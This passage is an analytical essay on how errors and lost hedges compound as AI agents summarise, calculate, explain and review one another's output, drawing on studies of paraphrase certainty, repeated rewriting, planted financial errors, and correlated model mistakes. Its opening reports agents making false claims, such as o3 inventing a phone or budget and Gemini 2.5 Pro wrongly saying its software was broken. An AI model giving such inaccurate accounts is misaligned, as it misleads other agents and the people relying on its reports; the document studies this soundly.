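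Agents were also sometimes misled by claims they could have checked. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept reporting that its software was broken, although it was often just misclicking. Other agents then began to doubt their own computers, which they could have tested.

Tekofsky presents these events as proof that such things can happen and warns against treating them as a controlled experiment. The Village had only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so another run might have gone differently. She also reports that GPT-5.2, a later model, has not shown o3's habit of inventing resources such as a phone or a budget. With fewer inventions, the other agents would have fewer false claims to accept, even if they were no better at questioning them.

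## How restating an error changes it

An agent that accepts a claim rarely passes it on word for word, because its job is usually to summarise the claim, calculate with it, explain it or edit it. Each of these can remove information a later agent would need to spot a mistake.

### Summary, calculation, explanation and editing

Suppose the retrieval agent in the revenue example had written, "The scan is poor, but revenue appears to be $840 million." A summary has to leave something out, and the qualification is easy to drop because the sentence still makes sense without it. If it is dropped, the next agent reads only "Revenue was $840 million" and has no reason to go back to the accounts.

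The result of a calculation doesn't show the numbers that went into it. Revenue growth of 86.7% could mean a rise from $450 million to $840 million, from $45 million to $84 million, or between any other two figures in the same ratio. A reader who has only the percentage can't work out the original figures to check them. If they also know last year's revenue, they can multiply it by 1.867 to recover the $840 million, so an input is hidden only when the other inputs are missing too.

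An explanation such as "The firm is buying market share" presupposes that sales rose sharply but gives no figure to check against the accounts. It would fit growth of 60% or 120% equally well. A critical reader might suggest a different reason for the growth, such as an acquisition, without asking whether sales rose at all.

Text written by several agents is often uneven. A precise passage may be followed by a vague one, or an agent may have left in a remark about a bad scan. Once an editor makes the tone uniform, readers can no longer tell a guess from a carefully read figure by the wording.

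These losses are much smaller when an agent passes on the original along with its new version. In the customer-service chains that Reid and colleagues found, this happens when the first agent forwards the customer's whole request.

### Uncertainty absorption and serial reproduction

People in organisations also draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. James March and Herbert Simon called this uncertainty absorption in *Organizations* (1958). The recipient can't easily judge whether the inferences are right and has to rely mostly on what they know of the sender. March and Simon didn't regard this as simply a fault, since an organisation in which every manager read all the raw evidence would get little done. But it gives a lot of influence to whoever is closest to the evidence, which in the revenue example is the retrieval agent.

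AI agents also pass on choices without their doubts about them, as *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* describes. In the paper's experiments, adding a signal of the earlier uncertainty reduced overconfidence in every model tested. The paper also argues that a single confidence score is a poor substitute for the doubt itself. The next agent can't tell from a score of 60% whether a scan was blurred or a set of accounts covered the wrong year, and those problems need different fixes.

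In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's serial reproduction experiments, described in *Remembering* (1932), one person read a story and wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and wrote their own, and so on. The stories got shorter and lost names and unfamiliar details. People also added connections that weren't in the original story, so a later version could make more sense than the original. Forgetting explains some of these changes in people, but a model has the previous version in front of it as it writes.

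### How often models change a qualification

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured whether models preserve hedges, words such as "may" or "suggests" that weaken a claim. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models had to paraphrase each sentence or rewrite it, turning scientific findings into newspaper copy and radiology sentences into plain language for a patient.

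Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then judged which version of each sentence sounded more certain, without being told which was the original. Its judgements matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical person's did, although the people often disagreed with one another.

Even when simply paraphrasing, the models changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64.0% of the scientific sentences and 24.3% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. In the newspaper versions, they changed it in up to 75.3% of cases. Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. Llama 3.3 was an exception on the radiology sentences, where it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. In one paraphrase, Qwen3 changed lung disease from a possible explanation of a chest X-ray finding to its stated cause.

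Larger models preserved certainty better on only some tasks. When rewriting newspaper text, Claude Opus 4.7 changed certainty in 55.7% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but the two had nearly equal rates when paraphrasing radiology text. Instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve certainty cut the average rate for newspaper text from 64.3% to 41.9%. The models also stopped raising certainty more often than they lowered it, and the remaining errors were split about equally between the two.

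Belem and colleagues also had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. For the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first pass. For the radiology sentences, the share that sounded more certain than the original kept growing, from 20% after one pass to 40% after five for Claude Haiku 4.5. That growth is slower than if each pass had independently strengthened 20% of the sentences still intact, which would have brought the share to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). One possible reason for the difference between the two subjects is that the radiology text had about three times as many hedges per hundred words, which left more for paraphrasing to remove.

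Summarising agents work on whole documents, for which the evidence is more limited. When the models paraphrased, simplified or summarised 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15.0% to 24.8% of the claims that could be matched to the original. Increases were 3.1 to 11.3 times as common as decreases. Belem and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because they have not validated the document-level judgements against human judgements.

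Summaries can also lose the limits on whom or what a finding covers. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It counted a conclusion as broader than the original if it dropped a quantity such as "75% of patients", changed the past tense to the present, or turned a result into a recommendation. The tense rule is strict, since many readers would see little difference between "the drug reduced pain" and "the drug reduces pain".

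Summaries by six of the ten models were significantly more likely than the original texts to give a broad conclusion. The exceptions were GPT-3.5 and the three Claude models. ChatGPT-4o gave broad conclusions in 65 of 100 summaries of medical abstracts, although only 20 of the abstracts had them. When Peters and Chin-Yee told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in summaries by human experts. All of these models date from March 2025 or earlier.

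*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined summaries of Japanese YouTube videos and found that conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A summary can therefore omit a speaker's hesitation and still sound cautious, and counting its hedges would not show which claim the speaker had doubted.

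### Rewriting the same text again and again

Several research groups have repeated Bartlett's design with models in place of people. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 texts through chains of 50 steps, with six models and five runs for each text. Depending on the chain, the agents had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers tracked the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

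To find out whether different starting texts would end up alike, they fitted a straight line, final value = *I* + *s* × starting value. If the slope *s* is 1, the differences between the starting texts survive in full, while a slope of 0 means that every text ends at the same value. They called 1 − *s* the strength of the attraction, and the texts move towards the value *I* ÷ (1 − *s*). For example, if a chain turns a difficulty of 10 into 12 and a difficulty of 20 into 14, the slope is 0.2, the strength is 0.8, and further chains would take both texts towards 12.5.

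Texts drifted most towards what the model typically writes when agents continued them, less when agents took inspiration from them, and least when agents rephrased them. Agents with more freedom therefore kept less of the starting text's character. Explaining a number probably allows more freedom than paraphrasing a sentence, so an explaining agent may cause more drift. But Perez and colleagues didn't measure whether the texts stayed true.

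Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They had small open models translate documents of 100 to 200 words from English into another language and back 100 times. They split each English version into single facts and scored it by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet check each fact against the original. Factual accuracy fell little with French, German and Dutch, and fell most with Thai. In the most complicated chain, with two models and four intermediate languages, the score fell to 0.054 by the tenth round, so only about one fact in twenty still matched the original.

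In one example of repeated translation through Thai, the original text describes a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. By the tenth translation, a bus is fined because of a large rock. By the fiftieth, the driver is gone, the fine has become compensation, and there is an explosion, but the text still reads more or less like a news item.

Rephrasing in English also lost facts, though more steadily. Tighter instructions reduced the loss in translation, and so did lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Peters and Chin-Yee likewise found far fewer broad conclusions at temperature zero. However, Belem and colleagues found that models distorted certainty more often at that setting. A designer who lowers the temperature to preserve facts may therefore lose more hedges.

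*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report led by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation, includes a case study with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with a humorous tone, and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Its share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. On average, each rewrite reduced the share by roughly 6% of its previous value.

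A wrong answer in this test could mean that the rewrite omitted a fact or changed it. The difference matters for the snowball effect because a missing fact may prompt the next agent to ask for it, while a changed fact gives that agent something false to build on. The test also requested new styles, which invited changes, and it used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

### Singh and Pawar's 346 false figures

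All these experiments start with an original text and measure how far the copies depart from it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) instead followed figures that were false from the start, through a chain similar to the one in the revenue example. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned these into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checked the narrative for internal consistency. After the first step, each agent saw only the previous agent's text.

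The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about real filings with expert-annotated answers. Ten produced no suitable numbers, which left 140. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output, creating 346 false figures. The program moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

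Singh and Pawar describe four states that an error passes through: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and "invisible", by which they mean approved by the reviewer. In their illustration, the researcher overstates Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3%, the writer blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves. (This error is only 12.8%, smaller than any the program was set to make, so it is presumably just an illustration.)

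In the first experiment, all four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and two detectors checked for errors at every stage. One detector was GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the filings. The other was a program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the evidence from the filings, and the researcher's unaltered output.

| Text examined | Caught by GPT-4o | Caught by number matching | Caught by either |
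|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's figures | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's calculations | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's narrative | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's final version | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points, more than half of it at the first handoff, when raw figures became calculations. The reviewer made little difference. In the final reports, neither detector caught 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%).

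Singh and Pawar report that 97.7% of errors were detectable at the first stage, although they also say that every error was. At least one detector caught each error at some stage. About 70% of the errors (244) stayed detectable at all four stages. Although they describe the loss of detectability as nearly irreversible, another 30 errors went undetected at one stage and were caught at a later one, possibly because GPT-4o's judgement varies from one reading to the next.

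The paper also doesn't report how often GPT-4o objected to correct figures, so part of its 72.0% could come from a general tendency to object.

In a second experiment, four other models looked for the errors in the researcher's figures, again without the filings. Llama-3-70B caught 51.4% and Qwen3.5-397B caught 87.0%, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 in between. Even Qwen3.5 caught only 85.6% of false dollar amounts, compared with 98.0% of false percentages. A figure for a company's costs can be 20% too high without looking odd. Singh and Pawar estimate that Qwen3.5 would catch only 60% to 65% of the errors in the final report, but they didn't test this.

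### Checking at the handoffs

A boundary check examines material at a handoff, before the next agent uses it. In their third experiment, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for the agents and placed a boundary check, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. Each gate was a simple program that compared the figures with the correct values, allowing a 2% difference, and attached a correction to the message when it found an error. Singh and Pawar compared this chain with one that had no checks and one that had a single check after the reviewer.

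| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| False figures surviving | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving false figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, out of 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The fall from 60.7% to 16.2% is good evidence that correcting figures early works when the right values are available. The first gate alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and the other two raised the total only to 76.9%.

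Singh and Pawar's comparison doesn't establish their conclusion that when to check matters more than how, because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them. It could not have lowered survival, so the gap of 2.3 points between the first two columns must come from chance variation between runs. A fair test would let the final check send the report back for correction. Such a check would have found many errors to send back, since number matching still caught 67.1% of the errors in the final reports of the first experiment. An agent would also need to rewrite any explanation based on a false figure, which is more work than replacing the figure before anyone has used it.

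The gates' effect on consistency is also hard to judge. Consistency was 0.51 points lower with gates than with a check at the end, but only 0.23 points lower than with no check, and the two chains without gates should have scored the same. Some of the loss came from gaps in the reports. In 87 of the 266 cases where a gate caught an error, the next agent removed the false value but didn't put in the right one. The model that scored consistency also didn't have the filings, so its scores could not reflect whether a report was correct.

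Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value. Such a low rate of false alarms is to be expected, because the program already had the answers. In ordinary use, someone would first have to get reliable values from the filings, which is the task the first agent failed.

"Surviving" seems to mean that the planted number itself still appears in the report. By that measure, a report that left out the $840 million but kept the 86.7% growth and the theory about market share would count as error-free, so the survival rates may be too low, with or without gates. The rates are also evidence against the claim that rewriting destroys the original figure, since without gates most of the planted numbers were still in the final report, where a reader could look them up.

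### Why the escape rates do not multiply

Singh and Pawar model the spread of errors as a first-order Markov process, which has a one-step memory. An error's chance of escaping the next gate depends only on its current form and not on what happened to it before. They calculate the escape rate at each gate as the share of errors that it didn't catch, which gives 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. With a one-step memory, the chance of escaping all three is the product:

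0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106, or 10.6%.

This product is less than half of the 23.7% that went undetected in the first experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The product covers errors that pass three gates in a row, while the 23.7% covers errors that two detectors missed in the final text of a chain that had no gates and ran on another model.

Singh and Pawar compare the 10.6% with the 16.2% that survived in the gated chain. They attribute the difference to gates failing to catch values that an agent had rounded or reformatted. But errors missed this way already count as escapes, so they can't explain the difference. The 16.2% also isn't quite the right comparison, because a planted number can drop out of the text without any gate catching it.

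The number that the product should predict is the share of errors that all three gates missed. The gates together caught 76.9%, so they missed 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. (That this is so close to 23.7% appears to be a coincidence.)

The prediction fails because the gates tended to miss the same errors. The first gate let through about 85 of the 346. If the later gates had caught those at their usual rates, they would have stopped about 48, but they stopped about five. A program that can't match "71200" with "$71.2B" at the first handoff is likely to fail again at the second.

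Multiplying the escape rates of successive checks can greatly underestimate how many errors get through. Suppose half of all errors are in dollar amounts and half are in ratios, and a check catches every error of the first kind and none of the second. Its escape rate is 50%, so multiplying the rates for three copies of the check gives 12.5%. But 50% of the errors escape however many copies you add. A different kind of check at the second handoff would help more than another copy of the first.

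The 89.3% is also misleading because each escape rate counts all 346 errors, including those that an earlier gate had already removed. Only about a quarter of the planted numbers were still in the text when the writer finished, so even a perfect third gate could not have caught many. The last column below shows how the gates did on the numbers that were left, assuming that they caught only numbers still present.

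| Gate | Caught, of all 346 | Escape rate | Planted numbers still in the text | Caught, of those still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the researcher | 75.4% | 24.6% | 96.8% | 78% |
| After the analyst | 51.7% | 48.3% | 70.2% | 74% |
| After the writer | 10.7% | 89.3% | 24.6% | 43% |

The narrative was harder to check than the raw figures, but nothing here supports the paper's statement that nearly 90% of errors are beyond recovery by that point. The errors left at the third gate were also disproportionately those the earlier gates had failed to remove, so some of the fall to 43% may be due to the kind of error rather than the writing.

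The model also assigns states by position in the chain. Whatever the writer produces counts as narrative, even if it repeats the false figure unchanged, as the writer does in the Boeing illustration. Measuring how much each operation hides would require classifying each error by the form it actually took. Singh and Pawar also use the product to predict that about 8% to 12% of errors would survive in a gated chain of six agents, which depends on the same faulty assumption.

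### What planting the errors leaves out

Planting the errors let Singh and Pawar know exactly where each one started, which is rarely possible with natural mistakes. But a program that changes one number in a finished text can leave others that contradict it, whereas an agent that misread the revenue might use the wrong figure throughout. Some of the planted errors may therefore have been unusually easy to spot at the first stage. If later agents then recalculated or dropped the contradictory numbers, part of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% would come from how the program planted the errors.

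Singh and Pawar didn't test errors below 5%, which they say may be more common in some fields. The gates accept any value within 2% of the right one, so they would miss many of the smallest errors.

They also didn't test handoffs that keep each figure in its own labelled field, with a citation to the filing. The analyst could then pass on the $840 million and its page number along with the 86.7%, and the writer and reviewer would still have a number to look up.

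## When agreement between agents counts as evidence

An agent's agreement should make a reader more confident in a figure only to the extent that the agent would have written something different if the figure had been wrong. After four agents have handled the misread revenue figure, their agreement may persuade a reader that it is right, but any agent that would have written the same thing either way adds no evidence.

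### Three reports or three copies

Suppose a reader has no information about a claim, such as "sales rose this year", and gives it a 0.5 probability of being true. An agent then checks the accounts and reports that the claim is true. This agent is right 80% of the time, whether the claim is true or false.

Bayes' rule gives the reader's new probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The reader multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The starting odds of 1 become 1 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, or a probability of 0.80.

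If two more agents open the accounts themselves and report the same thing, and their mistakes are independent of the first agent's, each report multiplies the odds by another 4. The odds reach 64, a probability of about 0.985. If the two agents only restate the first report, they would have agreed with it whether it was right or wrong, so the odds don't change and the probability stays at 0.80.

A reader often doesn't know which of these happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the two later agents copied the first. The chance of three matching reports is then 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8³ = 0.541 if the claim is true, and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2³ = 0.027 if it is false.

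| Chance that the later agents copied | Odds after three matching reports | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 | 0.985 |
| 10% | 19.9 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 6.3 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 4 | 0.80 |

Even a small chance of copying removes most of the gain in odds from agreement, because three independent readers rarely make the same mistake. If all three are wrong, copying is the most likely reason.

### What rewriting can and cannot add

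The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory. In words, a message made from a text and nothing else cannot carry more information about the world than the text did. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies it to agents. If *Y* is the correct answer, *C* is everything one agent has in its context, and *M* is a message it writes from *C*, then

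*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much, on average, knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The two sides are equal only if the message keeps everything in *C* that bears on the answer.

Dropping a qualification is a simple example of this loss. Suppose the retrieval agent is right about 95% of figures from clean scans and 65% of figures from poor ones. Half the scans are poor, and the agent marks which ones. If a summary leaves out the marks, the next agent can only treat every figure as 80% likely to be right. That is correct on average, but the agent now has no basis for choosing which figures to check first.

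The theorem limits how much information a rewrite can contain, but a rewrite can still make that information easier to use. The figures $840 million and $450 million already imply growth of 86.7%, but a reader who passes over the two amounts may find the percentage odd. The theorem also assumes that an agent has the message "and nothing else", but a model brings knowledge from its training. An analyst that knows the industry shrank this year has evidence that was not in the message. *PACE* (2026) adds that the argument for a single agent assumes a fixed budget of reasoning tokens and a model that doesn't get worse as its context grows. Separate contexts, outside tools and running code can all overcome the limit. A chain can therefore gain evidence at any step where an agent draws on something besides the previous agent's text.

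### What a reviewer's silence is worth

Unlike a copyist, a reviewer may object. If it flags a false claim with probability *d* and a true one with probability *f*, it stays silent about them with probabilities 1 − *d* and 1 − *f*. Its silence therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 − *f*) ÷ (1 − *d*), and an objection multiplies them by *f* ÷ *d*.

The table starts from a claim with a probability of 0.80. The last two rows use rates from *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, in which models were told to point out false assumptions in questions.

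| Reviewer | *d* | *f* | After silence | After an objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot tell true from false | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Catches few errors | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Catches most errors | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| That paper's main model | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A reviewer's approval supports a claim only to the extent that the reviewer could have caught an error in it. The paper's main model catches slightly more errors than the reviewer in the third row, but its failure to object is weaker evidence because it also objects to more than half of the true claims. When Qwen2.5-7B doesn't object, the probability that the claim is true falls very slightly.

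The editor in the revenue example would have approved the draft whether the retrieval agent wrote $840 million or $480 million, so its approval left the odds that the figure was correct unchanged. If the editor had checked the figure against the accounts, its approval could have been strong evidence.

To work out how much a real reviewer's approval should count, we need to know both how often it catches errors and how often it objects to correct figures. Singh and Pawar published only the first rate, reporting that GPT-4o caught 50.9% of the planted errors in the final reports. If it objected to 5% of correct figures, its silence would raise the probability that a figure is correct from 0.80 to 0.89. If it objected to 40% of them, the probability would rise only to 0.83.

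A reviewer's *d* can also depend on who made the mistake. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers to questions about medical images, without showing which model wrote each answer. Across 122,364 judgements, every model was more likely to accept its own errors, after adjusting for how readily models accepted each author's errors in general. Becker and colleagues found no such consistent weakness when models read falsehoods they had written on request. The difference fits the idea that a model has most trouble with mistakes it didn't intend to make, but the tasks were also very different.

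### Whether fitting together makes claims more likely to be true

The parts of the revenue report also fit together, which gives its reader another reason to trust it. Philosophers have long argued over whether such coherence should count as evidence. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they cohere with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces an influential form of the argument for coherence to C. I. Lewis, who compared beliefs to witnesses in 1946.

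1. Several witnesses can make a story highly probable by agreeing on it, even if none of them is very reliable.
2. Beliefs can support one another in the same way. Lewis called a set of claims "congruent" if each becomes more probable once we assume the others.
3. So the coherence of a set of beliefs is evidence that they are true.
4. This holds even if none of the beliefs has any credibility of its own.

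Lewis stopped at the third step. As *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains, he thought each report must have some credibility before agreement can add to it. Laurence BonJour went on to the fourth step in 1985. He also held that a coherent system of beliefs must be consistent, should have many strong inferential links, and should not split into unconnected groups or leave anomalies unexplained.

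The false revenue report does well on all of these. Its numbers are consistent, and the theory about market share links them and explains why sales should rise while the margin is low. But the report built on $408 million does just as well, with falling sales, a higher margin and a firm giving up its less profitable customers. The true report does too. Critics of coherentism call this the alternative systems objection. If several incompatible stories are equally coherent, we cannot use coherence to decide which to believe. Most coherentists, including BonJour, respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. In the chain, only the retrieval agent's reading was close to the accounts, and that reading was wrong.

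A more formal objection came later. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, credits Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann with proofs that coherence cannot raise the probability of a claim under certain conditions. The basic proof assumes that each report has no credibility of its own, so a witness is just as likely to give it when the claim is false as when it is true, and its likelihood ratio is 1. It also assumes that the witnesses are independent, meaning that one report makes another no more or less likely once we know whether the claim is true. We can then multiply their ratios. The product is 1 however many witnesses agree, so their agreement doesn't change the probability of the claim, which contradicts the fourth step.

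Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, starts with an inquirer who has several doubtful sources and little to go on except how well their reports agree. Such agreement can be strong evidence. In the example above, it raised the odds from 1 to 64, but only because the agents were better than chance and had not copied each other.

Coherence alone is not a dependable guide, even when sources are independent and partly reliable. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann conclude that no ranking of sets by coherence can guarantee, for sets of every size, that more coherent information deserves more belief when everything else is equal. How reliable the sources are and how well the information fits what we already believe can change which of two sets is more probable.

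*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, one coherentist reply, argues that the proof uses the wrong definition of a report that has no weight on its own. It instead defines such a report as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. Suppose each of two witnesses reports a claim 60% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. If only one reports it, the odds are multiplied by (0.6 ÷ 0.4) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6), which is 1, so they stay the same. If both report it, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, taking a probability of 0.5 to 0.69. So agreement can be evidence even when a lone report is not. But each witness in this example is still more likely to report the claim when it is true, so the reply does not help with sources that have no connection to the facts.

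The growth of 86.7% and the margin of 7.1% have some initial credibility because they come from an agent that is usually right. But they are not independent, since both rely on the same reading of revenue. If that agent is right 80% of the time, the probability the reader assigns to the revenue figure being correct should still be 0.80 after seeing both.

A separate reading of the operating costs would be different, because the figures could easily fail to fit together. Suppose another agent reads the costs correctly 80% of the time. If the revenue figure is right, revenue minus costs will equal the stated profit at least 80% of the time. If the revenue figure is wrong, they will match only if the second agent makes an error that happens to offset the first, perhaps 1% of the time. A match would therefore be very good evidence, multiplying the odds that the revenue figure is right by about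 80 and raising the probability from 0.80 to 0.997.

### The Niger uranium reports

In circular reporting, one source reaches a reader by several routes and looks like several sources. This happened to intelligence agencies before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of Bush Administration Claim that Iraq Attempted to Obtain Uranium*, the CIA's operations directorate reported on 15 October 2001 that Niger had agreed to ship several tons of uranium to Iraq. On 5 February 2002 it issued a second report with more details, including the supposed verbatim text of the agreement. Both reports came from the same foreign intelligence service, widely reported to be Italy's.

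The second report was only a fuller version of the first, though it looked like corroboration. Its extra detail would have been valuable if a forger could not have supplied it. By October 2002, US agencies had obtained the documents themselves, which were forged. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* recounts that Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, announced the forgery to the Security Council on 7 March 2003, and the CIA agreed four days later.

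In its *Niger Conclusions*, the Senate Intelligence Committee judged that until the documents arrived, analysts could reasonably think that Iraq "may have been seeking uranium from Africa". That fits the arithmetic, since even one report from a fairly reliable source raises the probability of a claim. But the agencies' joint estimate of October 2002 stated that Iraq was "vigorously trying" to obtain uranium. The committee found that this overstated what the agencies knew. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented in the same estimate and called the reports "highly dubious".

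The presidential WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes similar problems elsewhere. The short articles in the president's daily briefing could give the impression of confirming evidence just by returning to a topic, even when every report came from one source. Almost everything the agencies believed about Iraq's mobile biological weapons facilities came from a single fabricator code-named Curveball. CIA analysts gave his reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed.

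Analysts also believed that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the analysts took this as a cover story and therefore as further support for their belief. But Iraq's denial could not support that belief if an admission would have supported it equally well.

Someone forged the Niger documents, but officials who pass on a forgery in good faith add no more evidence than agents who pass on an accidental misreading.

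### Whether different models make different mistakes

A designer who wants independent evidence could have several models read the accounts separately, but this helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies.

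Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so agents that make mistakes should agree more often than if they picked at random. Their agreement is still just as misleading when a tempting answer explains it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

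Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, turn correlated errors into an effective number of judges. If *n* models judge which of two responses is better, and the average correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

*n*_eff = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

If the correlation between two judges' errors is 0, one judge's mistakes have no bearing on the other's, and if it is 1, they err on exactly the same items. The errors in ten judgements from small open models had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judgements. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one set of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their three judgements carried about as much information as 1.4 independent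 ones.

If two such judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 99.2% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, that falls to 94.9%. The second judge's agreement then reduces the chance of error by only about a third, instead of nine-tenths.

The formula also limits *n*_eff to 1 ÷ *ρ*, however many judges a designer adds. For a correlation of 0.56, the limit is 1.8. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models on rough numerical estimates, so 30 estimates were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. But *n*_eff describes how uncertain an average is, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. When they added weaker open models to the frontier ones, *n*_eff rose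 to 3.8, but majority accuracy was 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok panel.

The measured correlation between models' errors depends on the task and on how researchers score it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, several times the usual figure for human forecasters. The human figure comes from other studies, however, and some correlation is unavoidable because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 across models from six companies on 41 questions, but 0.21 when the same answers were graded differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, and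 0.90 among a group of other models.

Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee independence, though some pairs do differ usefully. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to identify such pairs in advance by compressing the answers of 38 models to open-ended prompts, much as a computer zips files. If two models' answers take up much less space when compressed together than separately, they share many patterns. On ten unrelated benchmarks, the least similar pairs showed about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs, after a correction for tempting options. Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, and the overall association between shared patterns and shared errors was modest.

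Running one model several times offers less protection. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed experiments in which 53 participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers to each question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Step-by-step reasoning cut the corresponding error rate of its smaller version to 28%.

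The best evidence in favour of agreement comes from *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026). Four models from different companies each solved a problem without seeing the others' work, and Liu used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one of the models. On the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this method picked a correct solution 56.7% of the time, and it never missed when at least one of the 12 was correct. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 solutions was right 36.7% of the time.

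Agreement is very informative in mathematics because wrong answers tend to differ. In Liu's model, the chance of a unanimous mistake is the chance that all *M* models err, multiplied by *s*^*M*, where *s* is the chance that an erring model gives the most popular wrong answer. With four models and *s* = 0.5, only one in 16 joint failures would produce a unanimous answer. A revenue figure also has many possible wrong values, so separate readers who made unrelated mistakes would seldom report the same one. But if a blurred digit looked like an 8 to all of them, they could all report the same wrong figure.

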